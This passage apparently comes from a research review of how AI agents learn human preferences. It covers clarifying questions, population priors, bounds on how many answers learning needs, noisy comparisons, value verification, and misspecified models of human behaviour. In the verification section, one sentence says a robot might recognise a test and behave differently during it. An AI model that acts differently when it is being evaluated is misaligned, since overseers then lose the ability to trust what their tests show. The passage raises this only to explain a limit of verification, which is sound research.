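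Open-ended questions led to significantly better predictions than the alternatives for articles and email addresses. For the stolen bread, they did about as well as people's own written instructions. The advantage for email addresses is less impressive because only the invented examples, not the open-ended questions, were significantly better there than asking nothing.

People found answering GPT-4's questions no more demanding than writing instructions, and often less. They also said the questions raised points they hadn't thought of. Such questions might change people's views as well as reveal them, but the groups who were interviewed judged the test cases much like the groups who wrote their own instructions. All the participants were English speakers from the United States.

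GATE stores what it learns as a transcript, which the language model has to interpret again for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) instead turns the conversation into a short list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold." Its system, CLIPR, first looks at examples of the decisions it will have to make. It then asks about a difference between the options only if the conversation hasn't already settled it.

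Hyk and Saisubramanian compared the two systems in a study with 30 people aged 18 to 30. Each system asked up to five questions about kitchen preferences. On decisions like those in the examples, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time and GATE 69.5%. On less familiar decisions, including some that had nothing to do with kitchens, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, which is not a significant difference. All but one participant agreed that CLIPR's rules described their preferences accurately.

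These systems worked fairly well because researchers had designed the questioning with care. In the PrefDisco study, Li and colleagues gave 21 language models a general instruction to find out, in up to five turns, what a simulated user wanted before answering. They tested each model on 10 sets of problems. In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and problem set (29%), the responses suited users worse on average than responses written without asking any questions. Later papers, including the one on CAPE, describe this as 29% of attempts, but each result is an average over conversations, so the share of individual conversations in which questions made the response worse could be higher or lower.

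One cause was that the models stopped asking questions too early. They asked only about 1.5 on average, and conversations with more questions tended to produce better responses (a correlation of 0.445). But when Li and colleagues fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, longer conversations improved the responses to social problems and made those in mathematics and science worse. They think the models also overcorrected, changing parts of a response that had been fine.

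Personalising also made the models less accurate. They solved 65.2% of the problems with no information about the user, 61.8% when they were given the full list of preferences, and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. The newest models in the study, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from 2025, so current models may do better.

### People whom the prior doesn't fit

A prior that helps with most people can mislead about the rest, and the harm depends on how many answers it takes to correct. Suppose a person belongs to a type that makes up 1% of the population, and each of their answers is three times as likely to come from that type as from anyone else. The odds in favour of the right type start at 1 to 99 and triple with every answer, so they exceed 1 to 1 after five answers. For a type that makes up one in a million, this takes 13 answers. A small number of answers can therefore correct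 the prior even for a very rare type, as long as the prior includes that type.

If the prior leaves out a person's type, the assistant can't learn it from any number of answers. The table of travellers has no row for people who always pay for speed but never want a refund. The assistant will take such a person for a business traveller, and if it then asks about refunds, the unexpected "no" will only raise the probability it assigns to their being on holiday.

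For a continuous quantity like v, the width of the prior affects how quickly the assistant learns. Suppose the assistant expects v to be about 20 dollars, with a standard deviation of 16, and treats each answer as a measurement of v whose error also has a standard deviation of 16. If the true value is 52 dollars, the first answer moves the estimate halfway there on average, to 36 dollars, and three answers move it to 44. If the assistant is overconfident and its prior has a standard deviation of only 1 dollar, getting halfway takes 256 answers, because making the prior 16 times narrower multiplies the number of answers needed by 16 squared.

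Language models seem to be about this overconfident. Arcanjo and colleagues asked for a plausible range for each quantity, and had to widen the ranges about 16 times before the prior adjusted to people's choices as fast as one with a fixed, generous width. They used the fixed width in their main tests, where people's own choices quickly outweighed the prior. In three of the seven datasets, a single observed choice made the uninformed prior equally accurate. A wide prior helps less, but it is easy to correct when it is wrong.

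This finding raises a problem for one version of MAPLE, in which the language model gives a range for each weight and everything outside the range gets a probability of zero. If those ranges are also too narrow, they may permanently exclude the person's true weights. Mahmud and colleagues also describe a safer version, in which the language model generates several sets of weights and other weights are less probable the further they are from these, but never impossible.

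There is little direct evidence on how priors work for people with unusual values. The best comparison in these studies is between countries. Two of Arcanjo and colleagues' datasets came from the same survey of new-car buyers in the United States and three Chinese cities. For the Americans, the language model's prior had a lower (better) log-loss than the uninformed prior, 0.989 against 1.101. For the Chinese buyers, it did worse than the uninformed prior, 1.150 against 1.100, so giving each of the three cars a probability of one third would have been better. The language model's prior still picked the right car more often, 43.6% of the time against 36.3%, so its main fault was too much confidence.

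The personal details seem to have added to the problem. When the prompt identified the person only as a Chinese car buyer, the language model's log-loss was 1.077, slightly better than the uninformed prior. It did worse than the prior only when the prompt included details such as the buyer's age, income and education. Perhaps the model inferred things from these details that don't hold in China, although the study didn't test this.

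We can learn even less about unusual people from the results for CAPE. Bose and colleagues excluded any criterion that fewer than three users cared about, because they couldn't estimate its correlations reliably. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the preferences that a population prior predicts least well. They also report averages over all users, which can hide poor results for a few. The digital twins in the previous section were less accurate for some groups than for others, and a prior learned from a population could easily have similar gaps.

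A prior also influences which questions the agent asks. If 2% of travellers need step-free access, the answer to a question about it carries at most 0.14 bits of information on average, while a question that divides travellers evenly can carry a full bit. An agent that can ask five questions and chooses them only for information gain will probably never ask about access, and the few people who need it will end up in a hotel with stairs. An open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", would let them mention it. The simulated users in the CAPE tests couldn't have answered this way, because their instructions were to volunteer nothing.

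An agent can hedge against choosing the wrong prior by combining several, for example one for each country the customer might come from. *Robustness of Bayesian Pool-based Active Learning Against Prior Misspecification* (2016) proves a limit on how many questions the agent may then need on average. Suppose one of k priors is right and the agent gives them all equal weight. The mixture then gives every possible set of values at least 1/k of the probability that the right prior gives it, so the average number of questions a strategy needs is at most k times what the mixture predicts. With three priors and a predicted average of six questions, the true average is at most 18. The guarantee doesn't hold if none of the priors is right.

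An agent can also watch for signs that its starting point was wrong. CLIPR tracks how often its decisions suit the user, asks for clarification when its accuracy drops unexpectedly, and accepts new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on past decisions. Hyk and Saisubramanian tested this by starting CLIPR with rules exactly opposite to a simulated user's preferences. The user's feedback significantly improved CLIPR's accuracy in all three simulated tasks. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR rejected 25 of the 33 rule changes that followed.

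But this recovery takes many more interactions than the opening conversation. The user has to accept or correct every decision CLIPR makes, and in the simulated tasks CLIPR could change its rules only after every 10 or 25 decisions.

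## How many interactions each approach needs

The approaches so far seem to need very different numbers of interactions. CAPE stopped after five questions, people in the donor heart study answered about 40, and Amin and colleagues proved a guarantee that allows more than a thousand mistakes when the agent doesn't choose its tasks. These figures are hard to compare because the agents learn different things and because one interaction can be anything from a single "yes" to a plan for every possible situation. Yes-or-no answers provide a common unit for measuring interactions.

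### The counting bound

An agent that asks k yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^k different sequences of answers. It can't reach more conclusions than that, so it needs at least log₂ N answers to tell N possibilities apart.

Suppose a person has d weights between 0 and 1, and the agent must place each one in an interval of width ε. There are then (1/ε)^d combinations to tell apart, and the number of answers is at least

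log₂((1/ε)^d) = d · log₂(1/ε)

For the travel assistant, v has 64 possible values to the nearest dollar, so learning v takes six answers. If the assistant also has to learn c, the amount the person would pay to avoid a layover, there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations, so it needs 12 answers. Learning ten such weights would take 60 answers. Doubling the precision adds one answer per weight.

No choice of questions can beat this bound, but the agent may have fewer possibilities to tell apart. If records of other travellers place v within a 16-dollar range, four yes-or-no answers are enough. If the agent only has to choose between a taxi and a bus today, one is enough. The agent can also ask questions with more than two possible answers. Asking someone to pick the best of eight trips can distinguish as many possibilities as three yes-or-no questions.

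### What mistakes cost

Now suppose each answer is right only 80% of the time, whatever the question. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats this kind of search as sending a message over an unreliable line. The message is v, and each answer is one symbol that may arrive flipped.

The formula for information gain shows how much one answer can tell the agent. A well-chosen question makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the agent's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit. Part of that uncertainty would remain even if the agent knew v, because the person still errs one time in five:

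h(0.2) = −0.2 · log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 · log₂ 0.8 = 0.464 + 0.258 = 0.722 bits

An answer therefore carries at most 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about v. Finding v to the nearest dollar takes six bits, and 6 / 0.278 is 21.6, so the assistant needs at least about 22 answers, compared with six when every answer is right. The minimum would be 12 if people were right 90% of the time and 207 if they were right 60% of the time.

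Even 22 answers would leave some doubt about the result. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out how many answers a search needs on average if its conclusion may be wrong with probability at most δ. When each answer is wrong with probability p, the number is approximately

(1 − δ) · log₂ N / (1 − h(p)) + 2 · log₂(1/δ) / ((1 − 2p) · log₂((1 − p)/p))

The first term is roughly the number of answers needed to find the right value, and the second is the number needed to confirm it against its neighbours. The formula becomes exact only for very large N, but as a rough guide, it gives 28 answers for the travel assistant if δ is 5% and 32 if δ is 1%. The factor 1 − δ comes from a trick described in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023). An agent allowed to be wrong 5% of the time can occasionally give up without asking anything, which lowers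 the average number of questions it asks.

To get close to these numbers, the agent should ask about the median of its posterior, the price that v is equally likely to be above or below. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015) cites proofs that this rule leaves the least uncertainty and that the expected error falls exponentially with the number of questions. Repeating each of the six original questions and taking the majority answer requires many more answers. A majority of 13 answers is wrong 0.7% of the time, so the agent would need 78 answers to get all six questions right about 96% of the time. Real people would also remember what they said before, so their repeated answers wouldn't be independent.

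Assuming a fixed error rate is optimistic, because under the Bradley-Terry rule people make more mistakes when the options are close, and a good search brings the options closer together. If v is 32.50 dollars and the assistant asks about paying 32 dollars to save an hour, the person gives the right answer only 51% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the assistant would have to ask about saving about 28 hours at the same hourly price. If it can't ask about larger amounts like this, halving the error takes about four times as many answers, just as it takes four times as many tosses to detect a coin with half the bias. The number of answers then grows with 1/ε² rather than log(1/ε).

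### Comparisons the agent receives and comparisons it chooses

The counting bound assumes that the agent picks its questions, but often it has to learn from comparisons someone else selected, such as those in a company's old survey. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies what an agent can learn in each case. The paper assumes that the features are known and that the person's utility is a weighted sum of them, with m nonnegative weights that add up to 1. It distinguishes the aim of predicting which of two new options the person really prefers from that of recovering the weights.

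When people make no mistakes, an agent can learn to predict their preferences from comparisons it receives passively. The number of comparisons it needs is proportional to m/ε, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the share of new pairs it may get wrong. This holds for any source of comparisons, as long as the new pairs come from the same source as the old ones.

Recovering the weights can be impossible from the same data. Suppose that in every pair the assistant sees, one trip is both cheaper and faster. The person always picks that trip, whatever an hour is worth to them, so even a million answers contain no information about v. The assistant will still predict perfectly as long as every new pair has an obvious winner, but it will fail once the faster trip costs more. Ge and colleagues use pairs like these to prove that no method can always recover the weights passively, even if the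 person never makes mistakes. Some sets of pairs do allow it, and the randomly drawn prices in the travel example revealed v, though slowly.

Mistakes make prediction harder too. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance of a mistake rises smoothly to one half as the two options become equal. Ge and colleagues prove that when this happens, no method can learn to predict efficiently from every source of comparisons. In their proof, every comparison is between the same two nearly identical options. The answers are almost coin tosses, so finding out which option the person prefers can take an enormous number of them. This matters less for an agent that only has to make good decisions, since choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal options does the person almost no harm. Under Bradley-Terry or a similar model with bell-shaped errors, prediction becomes efficient again if the pairs are well spread out,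 so that few are close to a tie and extreme differences are rare.

An agent that designs its own comparisons can recover the weights. If the person answers without mistakes, the number of comparisons it needs grows with m · log(√m/ε), where ε is now the distance between the estimated and true weights. The algorithm runs a halving search along each of m − 1 dimensions (the last weight follows from the others because they add up to 1). It stops when it has narrowed the weights to a box whose centre is within ε of every point in the box. For six weights and an ε of 0.1, this takes five searches of at most four comparisons each, so at most 20 comparisons in total.

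When the person sometimes answers by mistake, the algorithm repeats each comparison many times. If a clear majority of the answers agree, it cuts the range as before. If the answers stay almost evenly split, the person must be nearly indifferent, so the true weights lie close to that cut and the search along that dimension can stop. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the total number of comparisons is polynomial in m and 1/ε, so it grows no faster than a fixed power of them.

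Both algorithms need to be able to construct a pair of options with almost any difference in features. The assistant can easily make up two trips that differ by exactly one hour and 32 dollars, but a real timetable may not contain such a pair. Ge and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that people may find artificial options hard to interpret. The algorithm for noisy answers also relies on repeated answers being independent.

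### How mistakes can reveal values

A year earlier, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, had proved a more encouraging result about passive learning. They assume that people follow the Bradley-Terry rule and that the agent picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. With d weights and n comparisons, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

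typical error in the reward gaps ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

A reward gap is the difference in reward between the two options in a pair, and the typical error is the root mean square error in the estimated gaps over the pairs in the data. If the pairs never differ in layovers, a wrong estimate of c doesn't add to this error. A guarantee about the weights requires pairs that vary enough in every combination of features. The error in the weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

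Ge and colleagues explain that mistakes account for the apparent contradiction with the impossibility result, which holds when people make no mistakes. Suppose again that the assistant sees only pairs with an obvious winner, and that trip A is an hour shorter and 5 dollars cheaper than trip B. With β at 0.1, someone whose hour is worth 12 dollars picks A 85% of the time, and someone whose hour is worth 40 dollars picks it 99% of the time. The assistant can therefore estimate v from how often the person picks the worse trip.

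Relying on this would be unwise, because the assistant gets information from these mistakes only by assuming an exact formula for how often they happen. Most people would probably never choose a trip that is both slower and more expensive, however little they value their time, and the assistant would then conclude that v is extremely high. The guarantee also requires many more comparisons when mistakes are rare. Raising the limit on reward size from 1 to 5, which allows mistakes to be rarer, multiplies the number required by about 875.

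Small errors on the pairs in the data don't guarantee good decisions either. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which an agent that trusts its best estimate loses at least 0.1 in reward on average, however many comparisons it has. An option that hardly appears in the data can look best because of an estimation error. They avoid this by judging each option by the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. The loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, provided the data cover the best option well. An agent that can ask questions should instead seek out the pairs whose differences its data cover worst.

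### Watched purchases and expert advice

Economists have long studied purchases, a source of data that people provide without any effort. Zadimoghaddam and Roth (2012), in *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference*, consider a shopper who faces new prices and a new budget each day and always buys the best affordable combination of n goods. The goods are divisible, and each has a fixed value per unit. A shopper who buys all the available coffee and no tea must get at least as much value per dollar from coffee as from tea, which limits the ratio between the two goods' values per unit. Their algorithm keeps an upper and a lower limit on this ratio for every pair of goods.

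To predict purchases correctly with probability 1 − ε, the algorithm needs a number of observations proportional to (n²/ε) · ln(n²/ε). With ten goods and an ε of 0.1, this is about 6,900, or nearly 19 years of daily shopping, if we take the constant factor to be 1. This upper bound covers the most awkward patterns of prices, and ordinary shopping may require far less. Zadimoghaddam and Roth cite an earlier proof that if we assume only that a shopper prefers more to less, no finite number of purchases is enough for accurate predictions in general. An agent can always find values that explain a consistent shopper's past purchases, but those values may be useless for predicting the next purchase.

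An agent can also save a person's attention by exploring its environment alone and asking what to do only when it gets stuck, as in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL* by Amortila, Jiang and colleagues. Their agent assumes that the long-run value of each state under the expert's policy is a weighted sum of d known features. It tries weights that fit all the expert's answers so far, and gets stuck when it reaches a state where no action is consistent with those weights. The expert's answer then rules those weights out, and the number of queries grows only with d · log(1/ε).

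The agent also needs a great deal of exploration, which grows with 1/ε⁴, and must be able to return to the state it just left. This is practical in a simulator but not when every trial is a real flight booking. The agent learns a policy nearly as good as the expert's, but that policy may not reveal what the expert values.

### Checking takes fewer answers than learning

Suppose a person knows that an hour is worth 42 dollars to them and wants to know whether a new assistant agrees. Finding the assistant's estimate to the nearest dollar would take six questions. Checking it takes only two, which ask whether the assistant would pay 41 dollars to save them an hour and whether it would pay 43. If it says yes to the first and no to the second, its estimate is between 41 and 43 dollars. The person can check more precisely, without asking more questions, by moving the two prices closer together.

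*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to testing whether a robot's values match a person's. In one result, the test uses two specially built environments. In every state except the best and the worst, the robot can either stay or take a gamble that leads to one of those two. In the first environment, the odds are slightly too poor to justify the gamble by the person's values, so the robot should always stay. In the second, they are slightly better than they need to be, so it should always gamble. A robot that does both is guaranteed to lose at most ε, by the person's standards, in any environment with the same states and rewards. By contrast, learning a robot's reward function in a similar way takes a number of environments that grows with log(1/ε) and with the logarithm of the number of states.

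To answer each of these two queries, the robot must give its choice in every state. With ten states besides the best and the worst, the test takes 20 yes-or-no answers, compared with 60 to learn the same ten rewards to within 1/64. Checking still takes fewer answers, but the reduction is only threefold here, and the number of answers still grows with the number of states.

Sometimes a test can be very short because much of the reward function doesn't affect behaviour. In a small grid world with an island, Brown and colleagues needed only two comparisons to verify any rational robot. They tested whether the robot would rather go straight to the goal than wander, and whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water. In a driving simulation, a simulated person answered 100 comparisons, and the researchers then removed the redundant ones. In one case only six remained, and these still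 classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study where the researchers supplied their own preferences, the best accuracy was 72%.

The simulated person still had to answer the 100 comparisons before anyone could write the driving test. After that, the same short test can check every new robot without asking the person anything more. An agent could perhaps test the person instead, using two questions to check a guess about them that it got from a population prior. If people answer correctly 80% of the time, the confirmation term in Gu and Xu's formula suggests that this check would take about seven answers at a δ of 5%, compared with 28 for a full search.

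The strong guarantees hold only if the robot acts rationally on some reward function and uses the same features as the person. Without such assumptions, no finite number of observed actions can prove that a robot shares someone's values. A robot that picks between two actions at random will pass a test of ten actions about once in a thousand attempts. A test also can't show how a robot would behave elsewhere if the robot recognises the test and acts differently during it.

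### The approaches side by side

In this table, d is the number of unknown weights or rewards, and ε is the agent's allowed error, defined according to the aim. The growth rates omit constant factors.

| Approach | One interaction | Who chooses it | How the number grows | Main assumption | What the agent recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | A yes-or-no answer | The agent | d · log(1/ε) | No mistakes | The weights |
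| Halving with a fixed error rate p | A yes-or-no answer | The agent | d · log(1/ε) / (1 − h(p)) | Independent mistakes | The weights, probably |
| Comparisons with more mistakes near ties | A comparison | The agent | Polynomial in d and 1/ε | The agent can construct almost any pair | The weights |
| Received comparisons, no mistakes | A comparison | Someone else | d/ε | New pairs resemble old ones | Predictions |
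| Received comparisons, Bradley-Terry mistakes | A comparison | Someone else | d/ε² | The pairs vary in every direction | The weights |
| Watched purchases of n goods | One day's shopping | The shopper, given the day's prices | At most (n²/ε) · log(n²/ε) | Fixed values, no mistakes | Predictions |
| Demonstrations in chosen tasks | The best action in every state | The agent | log(1/ε) | The agent can build any task | The reward function |
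| Demonstrations in tasks from outside | The best policy, after a mistake | Circumstances | At most d² · log(d/ε) | Someone checks every proposal | Acceptable behaviour |
| Expert advice | The expert's action in one state | The agent | d · log(1/ε) | The agent can explore freely | A policy |
| Hypothetical situations (CRED) | A comparison in an imagined environment | The agent | No proven rate; 15 in simulations | The same weights apply in reality | The weights |
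| Population prior (CAPE) | An answer about one criterion | The agent | No proven rate; five in the main tests | New people resemble earlier ones | A likely profile |
| Predicted answers | A considered judgement | Chance | In proportion to the number of decisions | Predictions hold where nobody checks | Likely judgements |
| Verification | A robot's choice in every state | The tester | Two | The tester knows the person's values | A pass or a fail |

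The growth rates alone don't determine which approach is easiest for people, because a demonstration and a yes-or-no answer take different amounts of effort. Demonstrations in chosen tasks have the slowest growth of any learning method in the table, but each one covers every state. A comparison isn't always quicker than a demonstration, as Koppol and colleagues found with their spacecraft game.

A fairer measure is how much the agent learns per minute of the person's time. If a comparison takes ten seconds and carries 0.278 bits, 30 comparisons take five minutes and give the agent at most 8.3 bits. A five-minute demonstration is a better use of the person's time only if it gives the agent more than that.

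## When people's answers do not fit the model

The figure of 8.3 bits in that estimate is based on the assumption that people decide in the way the agent's model describes. *Misspecification* is a mismatch between the model and how the person really decides. It does the most harm when the agent has few interactions, because each answer strongly affects what the agent concludes and few later answers can correct a mistake.

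### One wrong answer at the start

Suppose an hour is worth 25 dollars to the person, and the travel assistant halves the range of possible values after each answer, as if people never made mistakes. It asks whether they would pay 32 dollars to save an hour, and they say yes by mistake. The assistant discards every value below 32, including the true one. The remaining five answers are correct, but they can only narrow down a range in which every value is too high.

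A second assistant assumes that each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and updates by Bayes' rule, so it never rules out a value completely. It always asks about the median of its posterior.

| Question | Halving asks about | Answer | Range left | Second assistant asks about | Answer | Its probability that v is below 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Yes (wrong) | 32–64 | 32 | Yes (wrong) | 20% |
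| 2 | 48 | No | 32–48 | 44 | No | 32% |
| 3 | 40 | No | 32–40 | 36.50 | No | 51% |
| 4 | 36 | No | 32–36 | 31.25 | No | 80% |
| 5 | 34 | No | 32–34 | 19.53 | Yes | 69% |
| 6 | 33 | No | 32–33 | 26.86 | No | 88% |

The first assistant ends up certain that an hour is worth between 32 and 33 dollars. The second has almost repeated the first question by the time it asks its fourth. After six answers, it assigns a 48% probability to the most likely range, about 20 to 27 dollars. This range is much less precise, but it contains the true value.

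Even careful people will often mislead the first assistant. Someone who answers correctly 95% of the time has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in six answers.

Oh and colleagues use this kind of update to personalise a language model. In one simulated run, the second answer was wrong and moved the estimate away from the user's true weights, but the estimate began to recover with the next answer. They also prove that the usual Bradley-Terry update, with a guessed β, isn't guaranteed to find the true weights even after unlimited random questions. In their example, the curved shape of the Bradley-Terry rule pulled the estimate towards the weights of a user who cares about only one quality.

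### Simulated people who break the assumptions

An allowance for error covers occasional slips, but people can also change their minds or decide by rules that the agent's model can't express. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated such people to test whether it still helps for the agent to choose its questions. They had in mind moral choices such as which of two patients should get a donor kidney.

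Each simulated person compared pairs of options described by 3 to 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The agent assumed that each person scored an option by a weighted sum of its features. It picked its questions at random or by one of two active methods. The Bayesian method chose the question with the highest information gain, and the boundary method chose the pair closest to a tie under the agent's current estimate of the weights. Keswani and colleagues then checked how many of 1,000 new choices the learned weights predicted correctly, averaging over 50 simulated people.

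In the first set of tests, people's preferences changed after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some people dropped every feature except one, some went from one feature to many, and some switched to entirely new weights. In other tests, people decided by if-then rules, let the weight on one feature depend on another (the number of dependents might matter more for a young patient), or considered features missing from the agent's model.

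The last tests compared two kinds of noise. With *response noise*, the person makes mistakes, mostly when the options are close, but their weights stay fixed. With *preference noise*, the weights themselves vary from one question to the next.

| How people departed from the model | When active questions beat random ones | When they did about the same or worse |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences changed partway | Bayesian method with five features | Both methods with ten features and a late change |
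| If-then rules | Bayesian method with many features, slightly | Both methods with few features |
| Features that interact | Few interactions | Many interactions |
| Features unknown to the agent | Few missing | Many missing |
| Response noise | Bayesian method, even with a lot of noise | Boundary method with a lot of noise |
| Preference noise | Only when the noise was very small | Nearly always |

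Active questions were always better than random ones until people's preferences changed. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered quickly. If people simplified their preferences after 10 questions, it was ahead of random questions again within another 10. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, neither active method regained its lead within the 50 questions, and sometimes they did worse than random questions.

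An active method bases its questions on earlier answers. An assistant that has narrowed v to between 30 and 34 dollars will only ask about prices in that range. If v then jumps to 50, the person says yes every time, which reveals little about the new value. Random prices would sometimes land near 50, where the answers would reveal more.

Preference noise is harder to deal with than response noise because higher stakes don't reduce it. When v was fixed, a question about saving four hours led to fewer mistakes than a question about saving one. But if v is 25 dollars at one moment and 40 the next, the person will sometimes refuse and sometimes accept a price of 32 dollars an hour, however many hours are at stake.

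### How often people change their moral answers

Keswani and colleagues based their simulations partly on experiments with real people. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which patient should receive a donor kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

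The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people. When the choice was easy, they picked the same patient at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial cases, 12% to 14% of the answers differed from the person's own usual choice. In one of these cases, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, while the second would gain only 10 but had waited longer and had an elderly dependent. Only five people never changed their answer to any of the six comparisons.

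Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers. People could change each choice before it became final, but they did so less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. Answers were least stable when the two patients scored nearly equal under the person's estimated weights, as the Bradley-Terry rule predicts.

The weights also seemed to shift between sessions. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often the models agreed across all possible comparisons. Models of the same person agreed 83% of the time on average, not much more than models of different people (78%). Models fitted to a simulated respondent with a fixed rule agreed 89% of the time. So some of the disagreement comes from estimating each model from only 60 answers, but probably not all of it.

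*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study of the same kind, with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Models trained on individuals' answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate as that session got older.

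Many of the more stable people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, in which case an agent should trust their earlier answers, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should trust the later ones. According to the 2025 study, choices alone can't show which explanation is right for a given person.

Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, and many people dropped out. In the 2025 study, only 404 of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. People may be more consistent when they choose for themselves in familiar situations.

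### How watched behaviour misleads

Another problem for an agent that watches people is that it can't see the beliefs and habits behind their actions. *Data for IRL*, a research summary on what data an agent needs to learn human values, gives several simple examples.

False beliefs are one cause of errors. A person may take the long way round because they don't know about a shortcut. An agent that assumes they know about the shortcut will conclude that they like something along the longer route.

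The agent may also see only part of a journey, which many destinations could fit. In the summary's example, a short stretch of a path through a small grid left six possible locations for the reward.

Missing features can also hide the reason for an action. Someone walks to one corner of a room to pick up a key, then to another corner to open a chest. If the agent's data don't include whether the person has the key, the detour appears to have no purpose. In this case, a standard IRL algorithm inferred a reward along the way.

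Systematic irrationality differs from the random mistakes in the Boltzmann rule because it pushes choices in the same direction every time. Suppose a traveller values an hour at 40 dollars but considers only the next leg of the journey. On the way to the airport, they take the bus into town because it is cheaper than the train and just as fast, then pay 28 dollars more for a taxi that saves an hour over the local bus. Bus followed by taxi isn't the best route to the airport at any value of v. If an agent assumes Boltzmann-rational planning with β at 0.1, the v that best explains this behaviour is about 21 dollars, roughly half the true value.

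In small random decision problems and a driving simulation, *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's irrationality to inference that always assumes Boltzmann-rationality. Using the wrong model reduced accuracy much more than the irrationality itself did. For example, an agent that knows a traveller plans only one leg ahead can learn a lot from watching them.

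The agent can also be wrong about the person's options, such as when it doesn't know that the fast train had sold out. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they practically couldn't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available choice for the worst and learns the opposite of what the person wants.

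### People who are still learning

Most IRL methods assume that people already know how to get what they want. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) considers people who are still finding out, such as someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers most. The observer sees which films the person chooses but not how much they enjoy them.

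Suppose we know only that the person improves, so that their average loss compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The agent can then learn to make good choices for them by copying their latest choice. Its total loss is at most slightly higher than the upper bound on the person's loss.

But under this assumption, no method is guaranteed to learn how much the person values each option. Someone who slightly prefers thrillers to comedies and someone who can't stand comedies may both end up watching only thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that for any method, there is a learner for whom its estimates never become reliably accurate.

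The result is better for people whose choices gradually come to follow the Boltzmann rule. Such a person still watches a comedy now and then, so the agent can recover the rewards from how often they pick each option, provided it knows β and the sum of the rewards. Knowing how people make mistakes therefore helps a great deal, which raises the question of how accurate that knowledge has to be.

### How accurate the model has to be

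No model of human behaviour is perfect, so value learning would be unreliable if small errors in the model always led to large errors in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that this can happen in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. When people have a continuous range of actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, there is always some tiny bias that makes the inferred weights badly wrong. But the bias in the proof is very contrived, because it changes the probabilities of exactly the actions that appear in the data.

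Under a further condition, Hong and colleagues prove a reassuring result:

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2/c) · (average divergence between real and assumed behaviour)

The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for each action are from the true ones, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The number c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the weights. A better model that halves the divergence also halves the limit on the squared error, which lowers the limit on the error itself by about 30%.

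The condition is roughly that making an option more rewarding never makes the person switch away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where the condition fails, but in their experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward. This held for simulated biases and for a bias they estimated from real people's play. The result also assumes that a perfect model would identify the right weights from the data.

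### Separating values from irrationality

Hong and colleagues start with a model that is roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an agent can't instead learn a person's values and irrationality together from behaviour alone without making further assumptions.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An agent that watches the person for long enough learns the policy p(R), but many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same policy. For example, someone who takes the train to the airport may value their time and plan well. They may instead want to waste as much time and money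 as possible, but always choose the option that wastes the least. Or they may want nothing and take trains out of habit.

Every reward function fits the person's behaviour when combined with a suitable planner, meaning a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. Whatever the agent does, its regret is at least half the largest possible under some reward function it can't rule out. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because every reward function can still be combined with a planner that fits their behaviour in all of them.

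Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Running the planner on the reward function gives the policy. So any pair that fits takes at least about as long to describe as the policy itself.
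2. Three absurd pairs take hardly any longer. In the first, the planner always produces this policy and the reward is zero everywhere. In the second, the person gets a reward of 1 for each action that follows the policy and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, so that the person gets penalties for following the policy and seeks them out.
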